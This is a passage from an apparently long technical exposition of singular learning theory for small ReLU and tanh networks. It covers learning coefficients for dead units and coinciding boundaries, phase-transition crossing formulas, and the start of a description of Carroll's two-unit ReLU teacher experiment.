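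The procedure that finds the effective hidden-unit count of a tanh network does not apply directly to ReLU networks. Petzka and colleagues first remove zero-weight units and merge units that are active on the same side of the same boundary. They then rewrite each pair of units active on opposite sides of the same boundary as one ReLU unit plus a linear function, and combine all the linear functions into one, which needs at most two units. After these reductions, any two networks that compute the same function differ only by permutation, rescaling and reversal.

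### Exceptions of measure zero

Boundaries coincide and gradients cancel only when the weights satisfy exact equations, so these cases have probability zero. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, exclude them. Almost all networks are what they call general, which means they meet several conditions, including that no two units compute multiples of each other on any pair of linear pieces.

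Their theorem covers networks on a bounded region of inputs, with a single output, at least two units in the last hidden layer, and layers that never get wider from input to output. A network with two inputs and two hidden units qualifies. For each such architecture, there is a network whose function determines its weights up to permutation and rescaling, when compared only with other general networks. The proof constructs this network so that each fold can be traced to the unit that produced it.

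The theorem guarantees one such network for each architecture, but not that almost every network is like this. That stronger statement is false on a bounded region of inputs, because the weights of a unit that stays off throughout the region can change freely, and the settings with such a unit have positive volume. The stronger statement does hold for two-layer networks on unbounded inputs, where Petzka and colleagues prove that permutation and rescaling are the only possibilities outside the exact coincidences.

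The exceptions still matter, as they do for tanh networks, because a posterior sample can be very close to one. The functions ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.01) and 2 ReLU(x − 0.005) differ by at most 0.005, and only for inputs between 0 and 0.01, even though the first network has no exactly redundant unit. Phuong and Lampert found surprisingly little exact redundancy, but they suggest that the set of weights giving nearly the same function may be disproportionately larger than the set giving exactly the same function. The learning coefficient measures how much larger it is.

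### Dead units

Suppose both input coordinates lie between −1 and 1. A unit with incoming weights 3 and −1 and bias −5 never switches on, because 3x₁ − x₂ is at most 4. In general, a unit is dead on these inputs when its bias is below minus the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights, whatever its outgoing weight.

Dead units therefore occupy a fixed share of the prior. If the weights have independent standard normal priors, a unit is dead with probability 1/4 with one input between −1 and 1, and about 0.11 with two. Restricting a spare unit to this region in the two-input case adds −log 0.11, or about 2.2, to the free energy. This amount doesn't depend on the number of observations, so a dead unit adds nothing to λ.

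Carroll's classification leaves these solutions out. Carroll notes that a bounded set of inputs would allow more of them, but does not pursue the point. The omission matters for sampling because a dead unit can have large weights. Carroll's sampling experiments, which use inputs from this same square, classify units by weight size and can therefore leave a dead unit unclassified.

In deeper networks, units can be dead even if the inputs are unbounded. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, point out that hidden layers after the first receive only non-negative values, so a unit there with negative weights and a negative bias never switches on. In a network with one hidden layer and unbounded inputs, every unit with a nonzero incoming weight switches on for some input.

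A unit may switch on only so far out that it hardly matters. With Gaussian inputs, a unit whose boundary lies four standard deviations from the centre switches on for about one input in 30,000. To keep K below ε, the boundary has to be about √(2 log(1/ε)) standard deviations away. The share of weight settings that satisfy this shrinks as a power of log(1/ε), more slowly than any power of ε. λ is therefore the same as for bounded inputs, and only the logarithmic term changes.

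The number of inputs matters more in practice. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, fewer than one unit in 70,000 drawn from the same standard normal prior is exactly dead. Requiring the spare unit to be dead therefore adds more than 11 to the free energy, whereas giving it a zero outgoing weight adds only about ½ log n, or 3.5 at n = 1,000, apart from a constant. Units that switch on only in rarely visited corners of the input region also barely worsen the fit, so the usable share is larger than one in 70,000. Even so, the power law may favour dead units at sample sizes well below those at which they hold most of the posterior.

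The weights of a dead unit do not affect the error, so the data do not constrain them. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) takes this into account in simulations of noisy training. It calls a unit dead if its output is zero over the whole input domain and a network dead if its function is zero everywhere, and it does not treat either condition as permanent.

A unit can also be always on, which happens when its bias exceeds the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. Such a unit is linear on the whole square. One always-on unit and the output bias can compute any linear function on a bounded region, so a second always-on unit is redundant. This is a second way for the effective hidden-unit count of a ReLU network to drop on a set of parameters with positive volume.

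### A line of solutions with no cheaper end

Carroll illustrates the difference between zero-weight units and coinciding boundaries with the network

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x)

and the true function ReLU(x). There are no biases, both outgoing weights are fixed at 1, and the inputs are uniform between −√6 and √6. If the noise has variance 1/2, K equals the mean squared error, which takes a different form in each quadrant:

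- (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² when both weights are positive,
- w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² when only w₂ is positive,
- (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² when only w₁ is positive,
- (w₁ + w₂)² + 1 when both are negative.

K is zero on the line segment w₁ + w₂ = 1 between (1, 0) and (0, 1). At either end one unit has zero weight, while in between both units are active and share a boundary at x = 0. Carroll treats the ends and the middle as different phases and expects the ends to have the lower learning coefficient, noting that the valley in K is slightly wider there.

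We can check this by computing the area in which K is below ε. For ε below 1 it is exactly

2√ε + πε.

The first term is the area of a strip along the segment. The second comes from two half-discs, one beyond each end, and is the extra width that Carroll noticed. At ε = 0.01 the strip has area 0.2 and the half-discs together have area 0.031. At ε = 0.0001 the areas are 0.02 and 0.0003. The half-discs shrink faster than the strip, so the strip determines the exponent, and λ is 1/2 at the ends of the segment as well as in the middle.

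The ends and the middle therefore differ only in constant factors. With a flat prior and 100 observations, about 32% of the posterior has one of the weights below 0.1. At 10,000 observations the share is 21%, and it approaches 20%, the fraction of the segment that meets this condition. A standard normal prior shifts the posterior slightly toward the middle. Its density is 1.28 times as high at (½, ½) as at the ends, because splitting the slope between two units reduces the sum of squared weights. Every point on the segment gives a function that a single unit could compute, so the whole segment belongs to the one-unit phase.

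### A coefficient without analyticity

Watanabe's free energy expansion requires K to be analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Carroll's example also shows how a ReLU network violates this condition. On the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, K is zero for w₁ between 0 and 1 and equals 2w₁² for negative w₁. An analytic function that is zero on an interval of a line is zero on the whole line, so K is not analytic.

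The volume in which K is below ε can be measured even when K isn't analytic, and if this volume shrinks like a power of ε, the exponent still defines λ. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* gives an equivalent definition for analytic functions, in which λ is the largest number such that K^(−c) has a finite integral near the chosen weights for every c below λ. In Carroll's example, K is the squared distance from the segment, up to a factor, so the integral is finite when c is below 1/2, and both definitions give λ = 1/2.

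Without analyticity there is no general guarantee that the volume follows a power law or that the free energy grows as λ log n. One half of the second result survives quite easily. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, show that the free energy, averaged over data sets, is at most

nS − log ∫ exp(−nK(w)) φ(w) dw,

where S is the entropy of the noise. The integrand is at least φ(w)/e wherever K is below 1/n. Any region of such weights therefore gives an upper limit on the free energy, equal to nS minus the logarithm of the region's prior mass, plus 1. The argument involves no derivatives of K.

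Non-analyticity may matter more for other results. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) gives a theorem relating the local learning coefficient to generalisation error, assuming an analytic loss. Its experiments at weight settings where a ReLU network outputs zero did not clearly support the theorem, and the non-analytic case remains open. A learning coefficient from a theorem that assumes analyticity is therefore not safe to apply to a ReLU network until we have checked the volume.

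### What it costs to split a fold

In Carroll's example, the two units always have their boundaries at the same point. With biases, the boundaries can separate, and the resulting error is easy to calculate.

Take one input and a true function A ReLU(x − t). Let the student be

a₁ ReLU(x − t₁) + a₂ ReLU(x − t₂),

with positive outgoing weights that add up to A, and let δ = t₂ − t₁ be the distance between the two boundaries. Choose t₁ and t₂ so that their weighted average, (a₁t₁ + a₂t₂)/A, equals t.

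The student and the true function are both zero to the left of both boundaries. To the right of both, the student is a₁(x − t₁) + a₂(x − t₂) = A(x − t), which is the true function. They differ only between t₁ and t₂, where the error forms a triangle with base δ and a peak of height a₁a₂δ/A at x = t.

The integral of the squared error over a triangle is a third of the squared height times the base:

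(a₁a₂/A)² δ³/3.

If the input density is roughly constant near t, K is therefore proportional to δ³. Two powers of δ come from the triangle's height and one from its width.

For example, suppose the true function is 2 ReLU(x), the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the student is ReLU(x + δ/2) + ReLU(x − δ/2). The mean squared error is δ³/24. At δ = 0.2 this is 0.00033, with a maximum error of 0.1 at x = 0. At δ = 0.1 the mean squared error is an eighth as large.

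K is below ε only when |δ| is below about ε^(1/3), so a separation in one direction adds 1/3 to λ, whereas a quadratic dependence would add 1/2. Again, K is not analytic, because it depends on |δ|³, whose third derivative jumps at zero.

### Two inputs, two units

A student with two inputs, two hidden units and all biases has nine weights. Suppose its inputs lie in the square and the true function needs one unit, whose boundary crosses the square.

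Each unit adds the linear function aᵢ(bᵢ·x + dᵢ) on the side where it is on. This function has three coefficients, while the unit has four weights; the remaining direction in weight space is a rescaling that leaves the function unchanged. To reproduce the true function, the student has to match three coefficients and the output bias.

When the second unit is dead, only the first unit and the output bias affect the network's output. An error in any of the first unit's three coefficients or in the output bias adds a squared term to K, and these four errors cannot cancel one another. Rescaling the first unit leaves K unchanged, as does changing the dead unit's four weights while it stays dead. The learning coefficient is therefore half the number of errors, λ = 4/2 = 2.

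No solution has a smaller λ, because every solution has at least one unit on the true boundary, and changing that unit's three coefficients or the output bias always changes the function.

**Coinciding boundaries.** Now both units have their boundaries on the true one and are active on the same side of it. Their linear functions must add up to the true one, which again gives three squares, and the output bias gives a fourth. The two rescalings leave the network's function unchanged, as does changing how the units divide the slope between them. In the two remaining directions, the boundaries shift apart or turn away from each other.

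The distance between two nearly coinciding lines varies along the boundary as u + vs, where s is the position along the boundary, u is the shift and v is the angle. At each position the error is the triangle from the one-input calculation, so the total squared error is proportional to the integral of |u + vs|³ along the boundary. To keep this total below about ε, both u and v must be below about ε^(1/3) in size, so each adds 1/3 to λ.

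A small error in one of the four squares can't cancel the triangles cheaply. To offset an error of height δ inside a strip of width δ, the linear functions would have to be wrong by about δ over much of the square, which costs δ² instead of δ³. The contributions therefore add up, and

λ = 4 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3.

If the second unit's boundary crosses the input square away from the true boundary, its outgoing weight a₂ must be close to zero. This adds a fifth squared term to the four already in K, so λ = 5/2. λ is also 5/2 where a₂ is zero and the two boundaries coincide. There K contains a term a₂²δ³, and the region with small a₂ and a fairly large δ has more volume than the region with small δ.

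If instead the incoming weights and the bias are all zero, every small ball around that setting contains dead units, so λ is 2. *Dead Directions* (2026) considers a path that starts with both the incoming and outgoing weights at zero and moves both by an amount of order t. The unit's output then has size t², and K grows as t⁴, in both ReLU and smooth networks. K grows this way along a path on which the unit switches on, but with a bias and bounded inputs, other paths from the same point lead into the dead region, where K stays at zero.

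On bounded inputs there is one more solution, in which the first unit is active on the wrong side of the true boundary, and the second unit is always on and supplies the missing linear function. The reversed unit has three coefficients to match, and the linear function and constant add three more, so λ = 6/2 = 3.

When the true function needs both units, λ = 7/2. Each unit has three coefficients and the output bias adds one more, which makes seven squares. Subtracting the two rescalings from the nine weights also gives seven.

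| True function | Second student unit | K behaves like | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| one unit | dead | four squares | 2 |
| one unit | zero outgoing weight, boundary inside the square | five squares | 5/2 |
| one unit | boundary coincides with the first unit's | four squares and two cubes | 8/3 |
| one unit | always on, with the first unit reversed | six squares | 3 |
| two units | in use | seven squares | 7/2 |

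The one-unit phase therefore has λ = 2. Relative to the posterior mass near dead units, the mass near coinciding boundaries shrinks as n^(−2/3) and the mass near zero outgoing weights shrinks as n^(−1/2). At n = 1,000, these factors are 1/100 and about 1/32, ignoring constants. The differences are large enough to show up in samples, unless the prior makes dead units very rare.

Counting squares also gives the learning coefficient for orientation reversal. Carroll studies a true function with three units whose weighted gradients sum to zero, and suggests without proof that the original and reversed solutions may have the same learning coefficient and differ only in lower-order terms. Each solution has three units with three coefficients each and one output bias, which give ten squares and so λ = 5. Any difference in posterior probability between the two solutions therefore comes from constants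 such as how often the inputs fall in each region.

### A bound from counting weights

Nagayasu and Watanabe obtain their bound by choosing a convenient region of weights. All the spare units are dead, and each weight of the units in use lies within about 1/√n of its value in the true network. K is at most of order 1/n in this region, and the volume of the region is n to the power of minus half the number of weights in use. For one output, bounded inputs and one hidden layer, the coefficient in the bound is

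½ × (m(d + 2) + 1),

where m is the number of units in the true network and d the number of inputs. With two inputs this is 5/2 for a one-unit truth and 9/2 for a two-unit truth.

The volume calculation gives 2 and 7/2. The bound is higher by exactly 1/2 for every unit in use, because Nagayasu and Watanabe keep all of a unit's weights close to one particular setting, even though the weights can move along a curve of rescalings without changing the function. Allowing for this replaces d + 2 with d + 1 in the formula, which then gives the exact exponent as long as every true boundary crosses the input region and no smaller network computes the same function.

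Carroll uses 5/2 and 9/2 in place of the two learning coefficients. Each is an upper bound on its coefficient, but the difference between them does not bound the difference between the coefficients. These values give a gap of 2 between the one-unit and two-unit phases, whereas the volume calculation gives 3/2.

For unbounded inputs, the bound adds another 1/2 for each spare unit, because the proof requires that unit's outgoing weight to be small. The bound is 3 when the true network has one unit and the model has one spare unit. Subtracting the 1/2 that comes from rescaling leaves 5/2, the value for a zero outgoing weight. With Gaussian inputs, 5/2 is still too high, because almost-dead units lower the exponent to 2.

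The theorem also covers networks with more than two layers. The student may have more and wider layers than the true network, and the bound does not rise with the number of extra layers. In the proof, the relevant units in the extra layers are always on, so they pass signals through unchanged. The bound also holds when no parameter setting reproduces the truth exactly, provided the student is large enough for the remaining K to be much smaller than 1/n.

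### Treating each region as a linear network

Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* first removes dead units, then divides the input space according to which units are on. The network is linear within each region, and earlier work gives exact learning coefficients for linear networks. For a network with one hidden layer, the result is a sum of such coefficients over groups of hidden units.

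The formula leaves out the output bias, which adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient. With the bias included, the formula gives 2 for a one-unit truth with a dead spare unit and 7/2 for a two-unit truth. Both values match the volume calculation.

For two units with coinciding boundaries, however, treating the pair as one linear group gives 2 instead of 8/3. The linear calculation only checks whether the two linear functions add up to the true one. This would be enough if both units always switched on together, but a small change in their weights moves the boundaries apart. In the earlier example, ReLU(x + 0.1) + ReLU(x − 0.1) has the same total slope and offset as 2 ReLU(x), so the linear calculation gives an error of zero. But the two functions differ by 0.1 at x = 0, where only the first unit is on.

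Counting directions locally gives the same value of 2. The functional dimension of a ReLU network is roughly the number of independent directions in which small changes to its weights change its function. In *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) show that it is lower than the number of weights and varies across weight space. For the two-unit student it is 7 when both units are in use and 4 when one is dead, and halving either number gives the correct λ. The functional dimension is also 4 when the boundaries coincide exactly, because moving them apart by δ changes the function by only about δ^(3/2) in root mean square. That change is too small to count as a direction at first order, but it still restricts the volume.

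With bounded inputs, the discrepancy does not affect the λ of the one-unit phase, because dead units already lower it to 2, but it does affect how much of that phase lies near coinciding boundaries. The linear formula would predict that dead units and coinciding boundaries keep roughly constant shares of the posterior as n grows, while the δ³ law predicts that the share near coinciding boundaries falls.

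### Dead units in place of duplicates

In the small tanh network with one input and no biases, duplicate units had a lower λ (5/4) than a unit with a zero weight (3/2). In a ReLU network with biases and bounded inputs, dead units have a lower λ than duplicates for any number of inputs, because dead units add nothing to λ.

The δ³ law is only part of the reason. Each direction in which two ReLU units can separate adds 1/3 to λ, compared with 1/4 for tanh units, whose error is of order δ² but extends over all the inputs. However, rescaling leaves ReLU units with fewer such directions. With d inputs and biases, two ReLU units have d and two tanh units have d + 1. With one input, coinciding ReLU boundaries therefore add 1/3 to λ, less than the 1/2 for a zero outgoing weight. With two inputs they add 2/3, which is more. If dead units were impossible, the posterior of the one-input ReLU network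 would still favour duplicates, as that of the small tanh network does.

Each spare tanh unit increases λ, though by less and less as their number grows, whereas spare ReLU units on bounded inputs add nothing to λ. Each spare ReLU unit multiplies the prior mass of this dead-unit region by a constant (0.11 in the two-input example), ignoring the number of ways to choose which units are dead.

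## Where the calculations place the transitions

The formula n/log n = Δλ/ΔK estimates when the posterior moves from one hidden unit to two. ΔK is now the value of K at the best one-unit network, which depends on the true function and the noise. Δλ should come from the volume calculations, but those assumed that one unit can reproduce the true function, in which case there is no transition to two units. This makes a difference for tanh networks.

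### The crossing point

That formula leaves out the constants. With them included, and without the noise term that both phases share, the free energies are

- one unit: nΔK + λ₁ log n + c₁
- two units: λ₂ log n + c₂

The two-unit network reproduces the truth, so its free energy has no term proportional to n. The constants c₁ and c₂ hold whatever grows more slowly than log n. The phases have equal shares of the posterior when

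nΔK = Δλ log n + Δc,

where Δλ = λ₂ − λ₁ and Δc = c₂ − c₁. Dropping Δc gives back the earlier formula, in the form nΔK = Δλ log n (the crossing formula).

Suppose a tanh network has one input, two hidden units and no biases, and the true function needs both units, so λ₂ = 2. If the noise has variance 1 and the best one-unit network differs from the true function by 0.1 in root mean square, then ΔK = 0.01/2 = 0.005. If λ₁ is 5/4, the value for duplicates, then Δλ is 3/4 and the crossing occurs where n/log n = 150, near n = 1,040. If λ₁ is 3/2, then Δλ is 1/2 and the crossing is near n = 650.

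The formula cannot be exact without Δc. Doubling the noise variance is equivalent to halving the data, so the sample size at the crossing should exactly double, from 1,040 to 2,080, but with Δλ = 3/4 the formula gives 2,330. In this example, each unit of Δc moves the crossing by about 230 observations.

Chen and colleagues estimate Δc for a small ReLU network that compresses six inputs into two dimensions and reconstructs them. Its weight vectors can form a pentagon or a hexagon. The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.0206, and its learning coefficient is higher by 3/2. It also has larger weights, which a standard normal prior penalises by an extra 2.75. The formula puts the crossing at n = 601 with this penalty and at about 445 without it. The prior is only one contribution to Δc, and Chen and colleagues note that the constant terms are not well understood.

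When ΔK is zero, only Δλ log n and Δc remain in the free energy difference. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes "Type-B" transitions, in which the posterior moves to a phase with a lower learning coefficient and worse lower-order terms. Spare ReLU units show a similar change within one phase. A zero outgoing weight adds ½ log n to the free energy, while a dead unit adds a constant, −log p, where p is the prior probability that a unit is dead. Ignoring other constants, dead units become more common than units with zero outgoing weight once n exceeds 1/p². This threshold is about 80 observations for two inputs between −1 and 1 and about five billion for ten, although units that are off for nearly every input would lower the second figure.

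### Duplicates when one unit is not enough

The two values of λ₁ differ because of the error that one unit leaves behind. Let A tanh(Bx) be the best one-unit network, and let e(x) be its output minus the true function. Replace the unit with two copies whose outgoing weights are sA and (1 − s)A. Then move their incoming weights apart by t while keeping the weighted average at B. The output changes by about

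½ s(1 − s) A t² x² tanh″(Bx).

K now contains the product of this change and e(x):

K ≈ ΔK + ½ s(1 − s) C t² + a term in t⁴,

where C is A/σ² times the average of e(x) x² tanh″(Bx).

If one unit can reproduce the truth, e(x) and C are zero. Only the t⁴ term remains and contributes 1/4 to λ, so λ is 5/4. If s(1 − s)C is positive, K rises as t² instead, so the separation contributes 1/2 and λ is 3/2. The share s can still vary without changing the function.

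At small n, the t² term may be negligible. If e(x) has the same shape as the change produced by separating the copies, the t² term starts to dominate at about n = 1/(2ΔK), which is 100 in the example. For other shapes, it starts to dominate later. The volume penalty on the two-unit phase therefore grows as ¾ log n up to about 100 observations and as ½ log n after that. If we still ignore the other constants, the crossing is near n = 910, between the two earlier estimates.

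Adding inputs and biases doesn't change the lower value of Δλ. If K rises quadratically in every direction except the one that changes how the outgoing weight is divided between the copies, the one-unit phase has exactly one free direction, so Δλ is 1/2. Under the assumption that one unit is enough, Δλ would be 1 for a network with one input and all biases, because λ would be 5/2 for one unit and 7/2 for two.

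### Minima and saddles on the same line

If s(1 − s)C is negative, separating the copies lowers K. The duplicates are then at a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but K falls in some directions and rises in others. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, work out when each case occurs. They start from the best network with one fewer unit and look at the settings of the larger network that compute the same function.

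Copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weight gives a line of critical points, where the gradient is zero. For an isolated minimum of the smaller network, the type of each point depends on a matrix that generalises C:

- If the matrix is positive definite, the points with s between 0 and 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
- If it is negative definite, the points with s below 0 or above 1 are local minima and the rest are saddles.
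- If it has both positive and negative eigenvalues, every point on the line is a saddle.

A network can therefore move from a local minimum to a saddle without changing the function it computes. Fukumizu and Amari propose this as a cause of plateaus in training.

Fukumizu and Amari's first simulation uses one input and two units without biases, with the logistic function in place of tanh. In the true function, the two units have outgoing weights of opposite sign, 2 and −1. The best single unit has outgoing weight 0.984 and incoming weight 0.475, and the matrix is a single positive number, 1.91. They divided the outgoing weight equally between two copies of this unit, evaluated the error at a million random settings nearby, and found that it was higher at all of them.

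The opposite happens when the true function has two similar tanh units with outgoing weights of the same sign. Copies that split the outgoing weight into parts of the same sign can then separate towards the two true units, so K falls and C is negative. The local minima are pairs of copies with outgoing weights of opposite sign.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) extends the classification to any number of copies. When the matrix is positive definite, the local minima are the settings in which every copy has a positive share of the outgoing weight. When it is negative definite, they are the settings in which one share is positive and all the others are negative. Three copies with shares 1, 1 and −1 meet neither condition, so the network is at a saddle whenever the matrix is not zero. If the smaller network was at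 a saddle, every way of copying a unit gives a saddle.

### Can a saddle be the centre of a phase?

The free energy formula for a region requires the region's lowest K to be in its interior, and Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient at a local minimum. A saddle is not a local minimum, so any region around it contains points with lower K. If the region contains no local minimum, its lowest K is on its boundary, and its free energy depends on where we draw that boundary.

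With one input and no biases, C is a single number. Unless C is zero, part of the line consists of local minima, and the one-unit phase has λ = 3/2 there. With more inputs or with biases, every duplicate may be a saddle. In Fukumizu and Amari's second simulation, which used two inputs and three tanh units, the matrix had eigenvalues of both signs in many cases but was definite for some data sets.

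Setting a spare unit's weights to zero doesn't give a local minimum either. If its incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the network is at a critical point, but Fukumizu and Amari prove that this point is always a saddle. If only the outgoing weight is zero, the gradient is generally not zero, because the spare unit could help reduce the remaining error. A tanh network may therefore have a well-defined best one-unit function but no local minimum that computes it.

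The same is true of the zero function. For a single unit a tanh(bx) with both weights near zero, K changes by approximately −ab/σ² times the average product of x and the true function. If that average is nonzero, K falls when ab has the same sign as the average and rises when it has the opposite sign, so the zero function is a saddle. It can be a minimum only if the average is zero.

Dead ReLU units behave differently, because small changes in their weights leave them off. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization* that adding units that are off for all the training data turns a local minimum of the smaller network into a local minimum of the larger one. All the weights of the added units are free to vary. A ReLU network whose units are all dead and whose output bias equals the average of the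 data is also at a local minimum, even if that constant fits the data poorly.

Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, reach the same conclusion from the gradients. They define an escape neuron as a unit whose incoming weights can turn in a direction that lets the error decrease further. A critical point without escape neurons is a local minimum, and the converse also holds for networks with one output. A dead unit has zero gradient in all its weights and cannot be an escape neuron.

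The learning coefficient λ of the phase with a dead spare unit is therefore unchanged even when one unit cannot reproduce the true function. With two inputs and all biases, it remains 2, provided K rises quadratically around the best active unit. The two-unit phase has λ = 7/2, so Δλ = 3/2. For ΔK = 0.005, the crossing formula puts the transition at about 2,330 observations.

In a ReLU network, the existing error raises λ for duplicate units from 8/3 to 3 wherever the duplicates remain a minimum. Separating two copies by δ adds a triangular error at the fold, and multiplying this by the existing error gives a term in δ². Each of the two separations then contributes 1/2 to λ instead of 1/3. Dead units still have the lowest λ.

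### A true function close to a smaller network

If the true function is close to one that a smaller network can compute, Δc becomes comparable to Δλ log n. This can be seen in a simple model that Watanabe and Amari analyse in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine* and in a later journal paper, *Learning Coefficients of Layered Models When the True Distribution Mismatches the Singularities* (2003).

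Their learner has one outgoing weight a and N incoming weights b₁, …, b_N. It computes

a(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)),

where the functions eⱼ are uncorrelated and have mean square 1. If a is zero or all the incoming weights are zero, the output is zero. The set of these settings is the singular set. The true function is not zero, but it approaches zero as n grows, so that its divergence from the zero function is κ/n for a fixed κ. The evidence against the zero function, nΔK, therefore stays at κ however much data there is.

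To calculate the prediction error, Watanabe and Amari replace a with √n a. The posterior for the rescaled weights then approaches a limit that doesn't depend on n. They integrate over the outgoing weight exactly and use polar coordinates for the incoming weights, which leaves a one-dimensional integral to evaluate numerically.

A regular model with d parameters has an average prediction error of d/(2n), so 2n times the error is an effective number of parameters. For the layered model this number is 1 when κ = 0 and approaches N as κ grows. For large κ, it is approximately

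N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/(2κ).

The number of incoming weights determines whether the singular set helps prediction:

| Incoming weights N | Compared with a regular model with N parameters |
|---|---|
| 2 | worse when κ is above about 3.9 |
| 3 | worse when κ is between about 7 and 23 |
| 4 or more | better for every κ |

Watanabe and Amari evaluate the integral for N from 2 to 6. The differences are small at large κ. At κ = 10, for example, the approximation gives 2.05 effective parameters for N = 2 and 3.85 for N = 4.

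In the same calculation, the posterior leaves the neighbourhood of the zero function gradually. If we ignore the noise, the posterior density for incoming weights at an angle θ from the true direction is proportional to exp(−κ sin²θ). When κ is small, all directions are about equally likely, and the output stays close to zero for most of them. As κ increases, the posterior concentrates around the true direction. The concentration begins when κ is about (N − 1)/2, which equals Δλ because λ is 1/2 for the zero function and N/2 for a nonzero one. The crossing formula would instead require κ to reach Δλ log n.

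The difference comes from Δc. When the true function is small, the solutions include settings with small a, where the incoming weights have little effect on the output. More of the prior volume therefore lies near a solution, which lowers Δc by about Δλ log(1/ΔK). Subtracting this amount from Δλ log n leaves Δλ log(nΔK), which depends on n only through the product nΔK.

A similar correction applies to two-unit tanh networks when the second true unit has a small outgoing weight a. The data determine that unit's incoming weight only to within about 1/(a√n), so the volume around the truth is larger by a factor of 1/a. Since ΔK is roughly proportional to a², the ½ log n in the crossing formula again becomes about ½ log(nΔK). For such a true function, the estimate of 650 observations at ΔK = 0.005 is probably too high.

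Watanabe and Amari compare the layered model with a separate model that always predicts zero. The zero model has no weights to learn, so it has no log n penalty, while the layered model's penalty is ½ log n for any fixed κ. For large enough n, the zero model therefore has the lower free energy with probability one, even when the layered model predicts better. Within the layered model, by contrast, both regions have the same ½ log n penalty, and their shares depend on κ.

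### How sharp the change is

The log odds in favour of the two-unit phase are nΔK − Δλ log n − Δc. If log n increases by a small amount, the log odds increase by nΔK − Δλ times that amount. At the crossing given by the formula, this rate is

Δλ(log n − 1).

For Δλ = 3/4 and a crossing at n = 1,000, the log odds in favor of two units rise at a rate of 4.4 for each increase of 1 in log n. Moving from 10-to-1 odds for one unit to 10-to-1 odds for two units requires a rise of 2 log 10, or 4.6. At a constant rate, this would take an increase of 1.04 in log n, or 2.8 times as much data.

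The rate is lower before the crossing and higher after it, so solving for the end points directly is more accurate. The table gives the end points found this way for ΔK = 0.005 and Δc = 0.

| Δλ | Highest odds for one unit | Last n with 10 to 1 for one unit | Even odds | First n with 10 to 1 for two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 to 1, at n = 100 | never | 650 | 1,170 |
| 3/4 | 20 to 1, at n = 150 | 460 | 1,040 | 1,560 |
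| 3/2 | 1,160 to 1, at n = 300 | 1,790 | 2,330 | 2,850 |

The change takes about 3.4 times as much data with Δλ = 3/4, but only 1.6 times as much with the ReLU value of 3/2. With Δλ = 1/2, the one-unit phase never reaches odds of 10 to 1. Its share peaks at about 86%, and a sampling experiment would show it declining gradually from there.

A positive Δc would raise the one-unit phase's highest odds and move the crossing to a larger n, where the log odds change faster. A negative Δc does the reverse. True functions close to a smaller network have a negative Δc, so their crossing comes at a smaller nΔK and the change is more gradual.

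Data sets of the same size also differ in how strongly they favour two units over one. The log likelihood ratio between the true function and the best one-unit network has mean nΔK and a standard deviation of about √(2nΔK), because the noise can correlate by chance with the one-unit network's error. At a crossing near n = 1,000 with Δλ = 3/4, nΔK is 5.2 and the standard deviation is 3.2. Since this standard deviation exceeds log 10, or 2.3, one data set can favour one unit by more than 10 to 1 while another of the same size favours two by as much. Averaging the posterior shares over data sets therefore makes the transition look wider than it is for any one of them.

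### Fixing the first layer

Watanabe argues that these transitions disappear if the incoming weights are fixed at random values and the network learns only its outgoing weights. Each hidden unit then computes a fixed function of the input, and learning only changes how the network combines these functions. When the network also learns the incoming weights, the functions themselves depend on the data. The posterior can concentrate near one singular set at one sample size and near another at a larger one.

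The discussion section of Watanabe's paper argues this only in words, but we can check the fixed case directly. The output is linear in the outgoing weights, so with Gaussian noise and a normal prior the posterior is exactly normal. It has a single peak at every sample size, so no second peak can take over, and the peak moves and narrows smoothly as n grows.

Watanabe's formula for the prediction error also shows how gradual this is. Let ν be the mean square output of a combination of outgoing weights with length 1. For the independent combinations, with noise and prior variances of 1, the posterior mean is nν/(nν + 1) times the value that the data alone would give. Raising this fraction from 1/11 to 10/11 takes a hundredfold increase in n, compared with the factor of 3.4 for the tanh transition with Δλ = 3/4.

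Watanabe also claims, without proof, that models that do well at both function approximation and statistical inference have phase transitions of this kind. Learning the incoming weights makes an abrupt change possible but does not guarantee one. Watanabe and Amari's layered model learns both sets of weights, yet its posterior still moves gradually from the zero function to the true one.

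## Posterior sampling in a two-unit ReLU network as the truth changes

In a 2021 University of Melbourne master's thesis, *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Carroll kept the number of observations fixed and changed the true function. In *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, Carroll describes the thesis as demonstrating two kinds of posterior phase transition in simple ReLU networks. One of the two experiments directly tests whether the posterior will settle on one hidden unit when the true function needs two.

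### A teacher whose two units merge

The inputs are uniform on the square where x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The teacher has two hidden units:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3) + ReLU(−x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ − 1/3).

At θ = 0 the two weight vectors point in opposite directions along the x₁ axis. As θ grows they rotate towards each other, and at θ = π/2 (about 1.571) both point up the x₂ axis. The teacher is then 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1/3), which a single unit can compute. For 0 < θ < π/2, the teacher requires both units.

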